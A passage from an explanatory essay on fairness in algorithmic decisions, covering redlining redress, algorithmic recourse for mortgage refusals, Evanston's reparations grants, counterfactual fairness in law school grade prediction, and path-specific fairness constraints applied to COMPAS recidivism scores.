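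Anyone setting a redress target has to decide which of these policies to remove from the history. If only the HOLC maps were removed, Black neighbourhoods would still have faced the FHA's refusals, and the evidence suggests that present-day cities would look much the same. Removing all discrimination from federal mortgage programmes would make more difference, but nobody has measured how much. Hynsjö and Perdoni designed their comparison to hold the FHA's policies constant, so their finding that the maps have no effect today does not measure the lasting harm from the FHA. They write that measuring discrimination as a whole would require control cities where lenders ignored race, and there were none.

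Who is owed compensation also depends on what a programme sets out to redress. Aaronson and colleagues found that the maps lowered house values more in C areas next to B areas than in D areas next to C areas. Almost no Black residents lived in the B or C areas before the maps. A programme to redress the effects of the maps would therefore compensate many white families whom a programme to redress racial discrimination in lending would not.

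### The smallest payment that reverses a refusal

For their second study, So and colleagues used the 2020 records that US lenders must publish about their mortgage decisions. The data cover 3.1 million applications for conventional loans, which typically require a 20 per cent down payment, and 826,000 for loans insured by the FHA, which require only 3.5 per cent. Working state by state, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns an applicant's facts into a probability. Here it is the probability of getting a prime loan, meaning one at close to the best market rate:

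score = constant + w₁ × loan-to-value + w₂ × debt-to-income + other terms

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the model predicts a prime loan whenever the score is above zero. The model leaves out race and sex, as lenders must, but includes the share of minority residents in the applicant's district, which can partly stand in for race.

For each Black applicant whom the model refused, So and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu published this method, called algorithmic recourse, in 2019 as a way to tell people what they could do to get a different decision from a model. So and colleagues used it to work out what a government would have to pay. They lowered the two ratios in small steps and held everything else fixed, including income and the house price.

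Suppose an applicant has $15,000 to put towards a $100,000 house, so the loan-to-value ratio is 85 per cent. If her score is −0.5 and each percentage point cut from the ratio raises the score by 0.1, the ratio has to fall to 80 per cent to bring her score to zero, which requires a payment of $5,000.

| | Conventional loans | FHA-backed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused a prime loan in the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
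| Refusals a payment could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Refusals it could not reverse | 2,802 | 7,918 |
| Down-payment help, total | $891 million | none |
| Down-payment help, average | $41,256 | none |
| Debt relief per month, total | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Debt relief per month, average | $205 | $578 |

The FHA column has no down-payment help because applicants put down so little that lowering the loan-to-value ratio never reversed a refusal.

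So and colleagues seem to have assigned each applicant either down payment help or debt help, not both. Their wording implies both, since they write that the average refused applicant for a conventional loan needs $41,256 for the down payment and $205 a month for debts. But dividing the $891 million down payment total by $41,256 gives about 21,600 people, and dividing the $3.6 million debt total by $205 gives about 17,600. Together, these roughly equal the 39,028 reversible refusals. A budget that gave everyone both averages would be far too large.

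The 41,830 refusals are the model's predictions, and they cover about 31 per cent of Black applicants for conventional loans in the data. Among applicants of all races, real lenders turned down fewer than 4 per cent and charged subprime rates to about another 4 per cent. Black applicants probably did worse than that average, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the model predicts refusals for many people who got prime loans. If so, part of the $891 million would go to people who didn't need it.

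The authors' first caveat is that the public data contain no credit scores or credit histories, which strongly influence a lender's decision. They reply that a reparations programme could not change anyone's credit history anyway. That is true, but the missing data still make the estimate unreliable. A lender that refused someone because of missed payments may refuse them again even with a larger down payment, although the larger payment changes the model's prediction. Each lender also has its own rule for approving loans, so actual costs would vary around the estimates.

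So and colleagues call their figures a minimum because they count only people who applied in 2020. The figures leave out families who never applied because they expected a refusal, some of whom would apply under a real programme. The cost of debt relief is even harder to estimate, since the data give each applicant's debt-to-income ratio but not the total owed. In the paper's example, a borrower owes $40,000 on a car and pays $200 a month. Covering those payments for a year costs $2,400 and leaves most of the debt in place.

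### Evanston's $25,000 grant

The method can also test an existing programme. In 2021 Evanston, a city of about 76,000 people next to Chicago, adopted the first government-funded reparations programme for Black residents in the United States, with housing grants of up to $25,000. So and colleagues applied that sum to the Black applicants in surrounding Cook County whom their model had refused.

Of 1,843 refused applicants for conventional loans, 500 (27.1 per cent) would get a prime loan if they put the whole grant towards the down payment. Applicants in the county who needed down-payment help needed $33,289 on average. Of 2,266 refused applicants for FHA-backed loans, 1,513 (about two-thirds) would get one if they spent the grant on their debts over two years, at roughly $1,040 a month. So and colleagues conclude that Evanston might need to offer larger grants and work with local lenders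 on debt.

The test fits the programme only loosely. Under the City of Evanston's *Local Reparations* guidelines of 2021, recipients could use the money to buy a home in Evanston, improve one or pay down its mortgage. They could not use it to pay off a car loan, the option that worked best in the test. But two eligible co-owners could put $50,000 into one property, and recipients could add money from other housing schemes, so the grant might have reversed more than 27.1 per cent of conventional refusals. The county figures also include applicants in Chicago and its other suburbs, whereas the grant applied only to homes in Evanston.

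Many recipients of Evanston's reparations weren't trying to buy a home. The first 16 included some who chose help with an existing mortgage and at least one who chose home improvements, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Evanston announces first reparations beneficiaries have chosen where to apply $25,000* (2022). According to HUD, the federal housing department, the reparations committee at first rejected cash because recipients would have to pay tax on it. The city council added a cash option in 2023 after residents campaigned for it, and people have since spent the money on house repairs, a car and grandchildren, according to America's Black Holocaust Museum's *House repairs, a car, grandkids*. The number of mortgage refusals reversed is therefore a poor measure of what the programme achieved for these families.

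Black people who lived in Evanston as adults between 1919 and 1969 qualify for reparations, as do their direct descendants. Neither group has to prove that a particular policy harmed them. Other residents can apply if they can show that the city discriminated against them in housing after 1969. The city acknowledges a more local wrong than the one in So and colleagues' first study. The City of Evanston's *Evanston Local Reparations* page bases the case for reparations on the city's own zoning ordinances, following the principle that reparations must connect the harm to the body that pays.

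Evanston makes payments as money comes in, mostly from taxes on cannabis and property sales. In January 2024 a computer set the order of payment for 454 verified descendants (Evanston RoundTable, 2024). By June 2026 the city had paid out more than $7 million of a planned $20 million, according to Riddle's *Trump's DOJ asks judge to halt first reparations program in U.S. history* (2026). That October the head of the reparations committee was promoting the model to more than 100 other communities, according to WTTW News' *Evanston Reparations Leader Looks to Spread Local Approach to Other Communities* (2026). The city was also defending the programme against a federal lawsuit over its use of race.

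William Darity, an economist at Duke University, objects to local programmes of this kind. He told Acharya (2023), in *Community advocates celebrate direct cash payment reparations option*, that reparations must aim to eliminate the national racial wealth gap, which is beyond Evanston's means. On that view, even a grant large enough to reverse every refusal in Cook County would fall short, because a family can qualify for a mortgage and still be far poorer than its white neighbours.

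### Payments that follow the lender's rule

So and colleagues present the two studies as steps in one method, but no figure from the first goes into the second. They estimate what a D grade did to house values, and then calculate payments from the distance between each applicant and a lender's cut-off. Consider three applicants for a $100,000 house when the lender requires $20,000 down. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could estimate how much redlining had taken from each applicant's savings:

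| Applicant | Savings | Loss from redlining | Payment that reverses a refusal | Payment equal to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,000, and still refused |
| Second | $15,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Third | $20,000 | $12,000 | nothing, already approved | $12,000 |

Under the second study's method, the first two applicants receive the same amount, though one lost six times as much as the other. The third receives nothing because she saved enough for the down payment despite her family's loss. If the lender began to accept $15,000 down, none of the applicants would receive anything, even though the losses from redlining would be unchanged.

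To connect the studies, an analyst would have to trace how the lower house values affected particular families, what those families passed on, and the savings of today's applicants. The lending records do not show where an applicant's parents or grandparents lived. So and colleagues acknowledge that a lending algorithm does not account for this history, but their own payments do not account for it either. Any Black applicant whom the model refuses can qualify for a payment, including someone whose family arrived in the country after 1968.

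Housing discrimination worked through so many policies and private choices that each family's loss might never be reliably calculated, and So and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine what any one discriminatory policy caused. A government can more easily budget for the cost of getting a family a prime mortgage. This also serves the paper's aim of changing future outcomes, since the family can start to build the wealth that earlier generations could not. But it makes the payment a housing subsidy with a historical justification, and doesn't restore what families lost to redlining.

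In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) propose a stricter test, under which an algorithm would be corrected only for historical bias that researchers can measure and trace to the institution using it. This keeps the correction from exceeding the harm, but they admit that many biased actions would go without a remedy because nobody could trace who was responsible. Under this test, a mortgage lender founded in 2015 would not have to correct for any of the harm done by the FHA.

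So and colleagues also leave the lender's rule as it is. The redress rule in the earlier example approved 15 people who still lacked the wealth they would have had without the past policy. In So and colleagues' approach, the government supplies some of that wealth, and the lender applies its usual standard to an applicant who now meets it. The public bears the cost, and the lender takes on less of the added risk. But any unfairness in the rule remains. If an applicant loses points for the district she lives in, the programme pays more to make up for the lost points.

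The authors anticipate the criticism that their plan could contribute to another foreclosure crisis, because it helps people buy homes but not keep up the payments. They cite research which found that subprime loan terms, rather than borrowers' characteristics, led to more foreclosures, and this is one reason they count only prime loans as a success. They also accept that jobs, education and segregation affect whether a family can keep its home. Help with the down payment offers some lasting protection because it leaves the family with a smaller loan. Temporary debt relief offers less, because the monthly bills return when it ends unless it has paid off the debt.

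## Law school admissions and the prediction for a person of another race

So and colleagues could not work out how much redlining had harmed any particular mortgage applicant. Counterfactual fairness does give a figure for each applicant, by imagining the person with a different race or sex in an otherwise unchanged society. It was the first influential attempt to base a decision rule on what a person's record would otherwise have been. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues used it to predict law students' grades. Critics have since argued that it amounts to demographic parity, or that it rests on a mistaken view of what race and sex are.

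### The definition and its three steps

The definition needs a causal model with three kinds of variable. A is the protected attribute, X is the rest of the person's record, such as test scores, and U stands for background traits that nobody observes and that nothing else in the model causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with record x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

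for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a) is the prediction with the attribute left alone. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after the analyst changes the attribute and recalculates everything that depends on it. In words, the person would have had the same chance of each prediction as a member of another group. Both sides start from the same record, so the definition compares a person with herself and not with someone of another race who happens to have the same test score.

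The analyst finds the right-hand side in three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the person's unobserved traits from her record.
2. Action: change the attribute in the model's equations.
3. Prediction: recalculate the rest of the record, keeping the inferred traits.

Take an invented model of law school applicants:

test score = 60 + 10 × W + 5 × K

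first-year mark = 68 + 2 × K

W is 1 for a white applicant and 0 for a Black applicant. K is knowledge, which has the same distribution in both groups and an average of zero. The ten points represent the whole effect of race on test scores, including effects through school funding and the price of coaching.

A Black applicant scores 65. Abduction solves 65 = 60 + 5K, so her K is 1. Action sets W to 1. Prediction then gives a score of 60 + 10 + 5 = 75, which is what the model implies she would have scored if she were white.

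Now suppose the law school predicts first-year marks from the score alone, as 44 + 0.4 × score. She gets 70 as she is and 74 as a white applicant, so the rule is unfair to her even though it never looks at race. Predicting from knowledge, as 68 + 2 × K, gives 70 both times. The school can't observe K, though, and has to work it out from the score and the applicant's race. That turns the fair rule into

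44 + 0.4 × score − 4 × W.

The rule has to use race to cancel the effect of race. A white applicant who also scored 65 has a K of −1, and the rule gives him 66.

Kusner and colleagues prove the same point with the example of a car insurer. Drivers of one race are more likely to choose red cars, aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and only aggression causes accidents. A linear regression that predicts accidents from car colour is unfair, but adding race as an input makes it fair. Adding race doesn't work when race also affects the outcome, because the regression then includes that effect in its predictions. The developer instead has to estimate the hidden trait, such as aggression, and predict from it alone.

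### Predicting first-year grades

The experiment used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average (GPA) before law school and average mark in the first year of law school. Kusner and colleagues fitted their models to data from 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest.

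"Counterfactual Fairness" compares two ordinary models with two fair ones. A fair model could be built from facts that neither race nor sex affects, but the paper assumes the survey contains none. Its "Fair K" model instead assumes that one hidden trait, knowledge (K), combines with race and sex to produce the LSAT score, the GPA and the first-year average. Software estimates the likely range of K for each student, and the model bases its prediction on that estimate.

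"Fair Add" relies on a stronger assumption, that race and sex simply add to or subtract from a student's results. It first predicts each student's LSAT score and GPA from race and sex. It then predicts the first-year average using only the residuals, the amounts by which the student did better or worse than predicted.

| Model | Predicts from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
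| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The root mean squared error is roughly the typical size of a prediction's error, with large errors counting for more. It was about 5 per cent higher for Fair Add than for the full model, and about 6 per cent higher for Fair K. These results are from 2017 and cover only simple regression models on one dataset.

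They also measure only how accurately the models predict actual first-year averages. Kusner and colleagues thought that social factors might have biased those averages as well as the LSAT scores and GPAs. A model that correctly discounted this bias would therefore score as less accurate. The survey also covers only people whom a law school had already admitted, which limits its use for choosing among applicants.

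To test the two ordinary models for fairness, the researchers assumed that the Fair K model was true. They used it to generate students with their real race and sex, then generated the same students with either race or sex changed, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's predictions shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because the fitted Fair K model had only a weak link from sex to LSAT and GPA.

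This simulation could not show whether the Fair K model was true. Kusner and colleagues defend simulation as the usual way to test causal methods, and treat checking the model as a separate task. They acknowledge that the model can never be fully checked, because many sets of equations fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals.

### One applicant changed in an unchanged society

Imagining the Black applicant as white gives her the ten points but leaves the gap between Black and white applicants in place for everyone else. That gap would be smaller in a target world without the past discrimination.

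Suppose that past underfunding of Black schools explains six of the ten points and never affected white pupils' scores. Redress would treat the applicant as though she had scored 71. Under the rule that uses scores alone, she is 4 marks behind a white applicant who has the same knowledge and scored 75. She is 1.6 marks behind after redress and level under the counterfactually fair rule. Only redress requires knowing how many points the underfunding explains, since counterfactual fairness removes the whole effect of race, whatever its source.

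The applicant also has to live in the actual world after the decision. One reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what happens if banks lend fairly to women-owned businesses but customers keep avoiding them. Kusner and colleagues answered that their method "cannot change directly how society as a whole carry on with their biases". They hoped that fair loans would help more of these businesses succeed, and that this would slowly weaken the prejudice.

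In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, imagines a business owner whose neighbours are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction discounts the prejudice, but the owner may still default on a loan and end up in debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and ranking everyone else by the fair one. He also wants institutions to share the burden of failure, for instance through public or charitable funds for borrowers, or easier transfers for students who struggle on a demanding course.

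### Whether it amounts to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, use two theorems to argue that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, which equalises outcomes between groups. If they are right, a redress target built in the same way as counterfactual fairness might also do no more than equalise outcomes.

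According to one theorem, a counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity if the unobserved traits are independent of the protected attribute. Those traits then have the same distribution in every group. A fair rule's predictions depend on the traits and do not change when the attribute does, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group. In the invented law school, K has the same distribution among Black and white applicants, so 68 + 2 × K does too, and any single cut-off admits the same share of each group.

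Silva accepts this result for simple models, and the appendix of the 2017 paper already derived parity under similar conditions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the result again for a model of university admissions with no confounding (hidden common causes of an applicant's sex and the other variables). The link is useful because anyone can check parity in the data, and if it fails, either the rule or the causal model is wrong.

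Counterfactual fairness no longer leads to parity if the groups differ in some trait for reasons other than the effect of the attribute. Selection can cause such a difference. For example, if barriers discourage all but the most knowledgeable Black students from applying to law school, K will be higher on average among Black applicants. The rule 68 + 2 × K is still counterfactually fair, but it admits a larger share of Black applicants than of other applicants.

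*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) raises a deeper problem with the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Anyone who applies despite such a disability is probably exceptional, but a model that assumes equal traits in both groups would treat an average disabled applicant like an average non-disabled one. Silva replies that a well-built rule would rank the disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score, because the disabled applicant would have scored higher without the disability. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because how far the applicant should rise depends on how severe the selection was, and a model that assumes equal traits leaves this out.

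The other theorem is the converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, and Silva rejects it. Four invented applicants are enough to test it. The law school admits Black applicants who score above 65 and white applicants who score above 75.

| Applicant | Race | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Black | 60 | refused |
| Beth | Black | 70 | admitted |
| Carl | white | 70 | refused |
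| Dan | white | 80 | admitted |

The rule admits half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on what Ann and Beth would have scored if they were white, and at least two histories fit the table:

- Being Black cost both women ten points. As white applicants, Ann would have scored 70 and Beth 80, and the school would have made the same decisions. The rule is fair to both.
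- Ann went to a school that the state starved of money because its pupils were Black, while Beth won a scholarship for Black pupils to a good one. As white applicants, Ann would have scored 80 and Beth 70. The school would have admitted Ann and refused Beth, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

A rule that ranks each person within their own group satisfies parity. Silva proves that, when scores follow a bell curve, such a rule is counterfactually fair only if the scores a person would get as a member of each group are perfectly correlated. Nobody can measure that correlation, because nobody takes the test both as a Black person and as a white person.

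Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this problem by defining the unobserved trait as whatever the rule already predicts. For the four applicants, the trait could be "scoring in the upper half of one's group". By definition, changing an applicant's race does not change that trait, so the rule passes. But this assumes the first history without showing that it happened. Silva calls this mistake reification, treating a mathematical construct as a real cause, and points out that the 2017 paper says developers should base hidden traits on knowledge of the subject matter.

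The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter say that a parity rule needs a "trivial" modification before it is counterfactually fair, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that parity is not enough once the causal model is fixed. Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction is still a useful warning, because a developer who can choose the causal model can present any parity rule as counterfactually fair, and the data may never contradict it.

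They also reran the law school experiment with two simple methods that find each student's position within their group and assign them the matching position in the whole population. The errors were 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for Fair K and 0.908 for Fair Add. Fair Add was the most accurate, but its predictions clearly differed between groups, while those of Fair K and the simple methods showed no sign of such differences. Silva attributes a result like Fair Add's to a badly specified causal model and does not count it against the definition.

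Rosenblatt and Witter favour the simple methods partly because they keep the people within each group in their original order. They found that Fair K and Fair Add ranked 40 Black men from the survey very differently. Silva expected this, because the models use different information and the data predict first-year grades poorly in any case. Keeping the original order is a drawback in the second history, because it leaves Ann behind Beth even though Ann is behind only because of what the state did to her school.

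If groups A and B among the lender's 200 applicants have the same underlying traits, a counterfactually fair lender would approve them at equal rates, as a parity target requires. Redress is a separate aim, since it would still approve 60 applicants from A and 45 from B. Silva adds that versions of counterfactual fairness that remove only some routes have no simple connection to parity.

### Whether an analyst can switch someone's race

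The three steps assume that an analyst can reset a person's race while holding something else about the person fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that assumption. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the idea that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social categories because many supposed effects of sex or race are part of what the category is.

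Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. They argue that Mass and the papacy help to make Catholicism the religion it is, so sending every Catholic to a Saturday synagogue service instead of Sunday Mass would change what "Catholic" means. A causal graph could instead show being Catholic as a cause of attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Under modularity, an analyst could then change where Catholics worship without changing the meaning of "Catholic". Their claim is about the category, and they do not deny that an individual Catholic can skip Mass.

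Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to 1970s graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Kusner and colleagues discuss the same case and are willing to accept the difference if women chose those departments freely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, and that this association is the problem.

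They also ask what would be left of sex without such associations. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. But the rejection isn't wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, since nobody's place in society depends on their earlobes. They would replace causal graphs with diagrams of the practices that make up a category, and ask how its meaning would change if those practices changed.

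Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar view by comparing theories of race. On a sceptical theory, races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. On a constructivist theory, history and power created racial categories, and a person's race cannot be separated from them. They conclude that perhaps only a biological theory, which science has discredited, allows for changing a person's race.

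Kasirzadeh and Smart add that a counterfactual such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" can be true in one causal model and false in another. Models that were each meant to remove the effect of race ranked the 40 Black men differently, which gives some support to this worry. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a number, but they do not call for a ban.

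At one point they overstate what the method holds fixed, saying it assumes that everything else about the person stays the same. The second and third steps changed the invented applicant's test score along with her race. But the objection still applies to what the method does hold fixed. The model assumes that her K would still have been 1 if she had grown up white, and a constructivist can doubt that any such trait exists apart from the life she has led.

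Kusner and colleagues, who use causal models, reply that it is "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes, because claims of unfairness depend on race and sex having effects. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which is possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers already change the names on job applications to alter the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what it is to perceive race either. The appeal to perceived race works best for discrimination at the moment of decision, where changing a name changes what the employer sees, and is weaker for a test score that reflects twenty years of schooling.

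Silva dismisses the claim that race is too complex to be a cause as an "old favorite zombie" and compares it to doubt spread by interested parties. He does not discuss modularity.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) accepts that race is a social construct and that apparently neutral facts can carry its effects, so an analyst who changes a person's race should also change the attributes linked to it. Kohler-Hausmann calls this "fairness given the difference". The approach answers critics who object to holding those attributes fixed, but it still treats race as a cause of each attribute, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to.

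This objection applies less to a redress target, which removes a policy without changing anyone's race. When hospitals recalculated kidney function without the factor of 1.159, they did not have to imagine any Black patient as white. The objection is stronger when the wrong is larger. If segregation helped shape what race means in the United States, being Black would mean something different in a world without segregation, and today's racial categories might not fit the people in it.

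## Recidivism scores, predictive policing and the removal of unjust causes only

The counterfactually fair rule for law students removed every effect of race, including any that a law school might think it right to keep. Two other approaches try to remove only the effects that come from injustice. In one, an analyst names the unjust routes by which race affects an outcome and adjusts a model until race has almost no effect through them. In the other, a decision-maker leaves the data alone and asks whether a piece of evidence would still be informative without the injustice. Researchers have applied both to COMPAS, the tool behind the 2016 dispute over error rates.

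### The COMPAS score

COMPAS combines the answers to 137 questions about a person's criminal record, social surroundings, personality and attitudes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it before trial, at sentencing or in prison. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and most users treat 1 to 4 as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. The scale for violent reoffending uses a person's history of violence, record of breaking rules, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest. The company that makes COMPAS, now called Equivant, publishes these inputs but keeps their weights secret.

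Race is not an input to COMPAS, though it can affect many of the answers. COMPAS has scales for needs as well as risks. Brenner et al. (2020) explain in *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the needs part of such tools measures whether someone would benefit from services such as mental health care or drug treatment.

### Routes that count as discrimination

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a protected attribute on an outcome along causal routes that ought to be closed. In their example of a construction firm hiring labourers, they would close the direct route from an applicant's sex to the hiring decision, and the route through the applicant's number of children. They would leave open the route through a test of physical strength, because the job needs strength. For an accountant's job, they would close that route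 too.

They prefer causal measures to group rates because equal rates can hide discrimination. In another invented example, an employer considers people with and without criminal convictions, a trait that some states protect. It hires these shares of applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a conviction | 6% | 1% |
| Without a conviction | 20% | 5% |

In this dataset, 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women have convictions. The employer strongly prefers people without convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5 per cent of people with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of people without one. The actual rates are 6.0 and 5.2 per cent, which don't show this preference because the employer also prefers men.

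For COMPAS, suppose the only route from race to predicted reoffending, apart from the direct one, runs through prior convictions. The direct effect is then

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

E stands for an average, Y for the outcome and M for prior convictions. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if a person were Black but had the convictions he would have had if white. Only race changes between the two terms, so their difference measures only the direct route.

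Take an invented model in which

risk (per cent) = 20 + 10 × B + 5 × convictions,

where B is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one. If Black defendants have three convictions on average and white defendants one, their average risks are 45 and 25 per cent. Of the 20-point gap, 10 points come directly from race and 10 come through convictions. An analyst who thinks it fair to consider convictions would try to remove only the first 10.

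### The closest fair distribution

Nabi and Shpitser treat the data as a sample from a probability distribution p, which gives the probability of every combination of race, convictions, age and outcome. They look for another distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while keeping the unjust effect within narrow limits:

minimise D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) × log[p(z) / q(z)]

subject to ε₁ ≤ unjust effect under q ≤ ε₂.

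Here z runs over every possible combination of facts, and ε₁ and ε₂ are limits set by the analyst. They call the solution a "fair world".

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the probability under p to the probability under q for each combination of facts, then averages these logarithms, weighting each combination by its probability under p. It is zero when p and q are identical. If p is a fair coin, D is 0.02 when q is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and 0.51 when q lands heads 90 per cent of the time.

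Nobody knows p exactly, so the analyst fits a model to the records. Ordinarily, the analyst picks the settings that make the observed records most probable, which also brings the model as close as possible to p in this sense. Nabi and Shpitser also maximise the probability of the records, but allow only settings that keep the unjust effect within the limits.

In a simple linear model, the closest distribution that closes the direct route completely is found by dropping race and fitting the model again. This can move some of the direct effect to the route the analyst left open. Suppose the invented model has equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and that convictions have a standard deviation of two within each group. Without race, the weight on each conviction rises from 5 to 6, because convictions now partly stand in for race. The gap between the groups falls from 20 points to 12,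 although the open route accounted for only 10 of the original 20. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example had the same problem when it predicted accidents from car colour without using race.

A new defendant's record comes from the actual world, so it doesn't fit a model of the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser keep the facts whose distribution they left unchanged, such as age, and average over the others. They accept that this discards information about the person, since using all of it "as effectively as possible" leads to discrimination.

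### Experiments on reoffending and income

The first experiment used ProPublica's records from Broward County to predict whether Black and white defendants would reoffend. Nabi and Shpitser assumed, for illustration, that only the direct effect of race was unfair. The second used a standard dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They removed the direct effect of sex on income and the effects that pass first through marriage, since marriage may raise men's earnings and lower women's.

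Both effects are odds ratios, so 1 means no effect. In each experiment, the researchers held the effect between 0.95 and 1.05.

| | Reoffending | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust effect before the constraint | 1.3 | 3.16 |
| Accuracy of the unconstrained model | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy without race or sex | 64.0% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the constrained model | 66.4% | 72% |

An odds ratio of 1.3 means that changing only a white defendant's race would raise a 40 per cent chance of reoffending to about 46 per cent. The constrained model was more accurate than the model without race, probably because it could still use race as long as the average effect stayed small. A model can meet such a constraint even if race raises the prediction for some defendants and lowers it for others.

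The constrained income model lost ten percentage points of accuracy. Much of that loss probably occurred because the model predicted new people's incomes from their sex, age and nationality and ignored their education, job and working hours. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate. Removing sex as an input did not reduce accuracy, but sex still affected the predictions through marriage.

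These results date from 2017, and the reoffending data have a known fault. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year files kept people screened after 1 April 2014 only if they had reoffended. The files therefore overstate the rate of reoffending, and accuracy figures based on them are less reliable.

Nabi and Shpitser also tried to measure discrimination in COMPAS itself. They had neither its formula nor all its inputs, so they approximated it from prior convictions, age and sex. They estimated the direct effect of race at 2.1, and their "best guess" was that the tool is severely discriminatory. But in a graph with only one mediator, the direct effect includes every route the graph leaves out. Race may affect a defendant's score through jobs, schooling or friends, all of which the COMPAS questionnaire covers. The estimate suggests that something linked to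 race matters besides convictions, age and sex, but it can't show which of these routes is unjust.

### From fair predictions to fair decisions

An official can still act on a fair prediction in a discriminatory way. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) extended the method from predictions to rules for making decisions. Their main example is a child-abuse hotline that decides which families a caseworker should visit. They wanted to address both the past discrimination that may have distorted the hotline's records and any discrimination that a new rule may add.

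In their example, race should not directly affect whether a family gets a visit, though it might reasonably affect this through facts that predict abuse. Race should also not affect whether the authorities take a child away, either directly or through the decision to visit.

The agency controls its visits but not everything that happens to the child afterwards. Nabi and colleagues therefore change only the parts of the model that describe race and the permitted mediators, and leave decisions and outcomes unconstrained. According to their theorem, the unjust effects are zero in the resulting distribution, whichever rule the agency adopts.

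The theorem assumes that suitable changes exist, but sometimes none do. In the invented model of reoffending, being Black adds 10 points of risk however many convictions a person has. Changing how many people have convictions would not remove those 10 points.

The method also limits what information about a family the agency may use. A new family's race and mediators come from the actual world, so the rule must either average over them or replace them with random draws from the fair model. Oddly, this means that the rule does not use an individual family's facts even when the analyst has declared them fair to consider.

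Nabi and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated records with two decisions in a row. The decisions already in the data had an average outcome of 4.8. With one learning method, the best unrestricted rule achieved 7.2 and the fair rule 6.1. With a second method, they achieved 7.6 and 6.3. The fair rules did worse than the unrestricted ones but better than existing practice.

They then used records of 5,278 Black and white defendants to choose whom to jail before trial. The data did not show who had been jailed, so they assumed that everyone with a COMPAS score of 7 or more, about 29 per cent of the defendants, had been. They also had to invent a measure of success. Releasing someone who does not reoffend scores 1, jailing anyone scores −1, and releasing someone who reoffends scores −θ, where θ measures how bad that mistake is.

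With these scores, releasing a defendant whose chance of reoffending is r has an expected score of (1 − r) − θr. Under an unrestricted rule, jail is therefore better when r is above 2 / (1 + θ), which is 67 per cent when θ is 2 and 50 per cent when θ is 3.

When θ was between 2 and 3, the fair and unrestricted rules differed, but both jailed fewer people than the assumed existing practice. When θ was above 3, both jailed more. For most values of θ, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in jailing but did not close it. Blocking the causal path through prior convictions would have narrowed it further. The value of θ may therefore matter more than the fairness constraint to someone who wants fewer Black defendants in jail, and Nabi and colleagues stress that the choice of θ is "not innocuous".

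### Who chooses the routes

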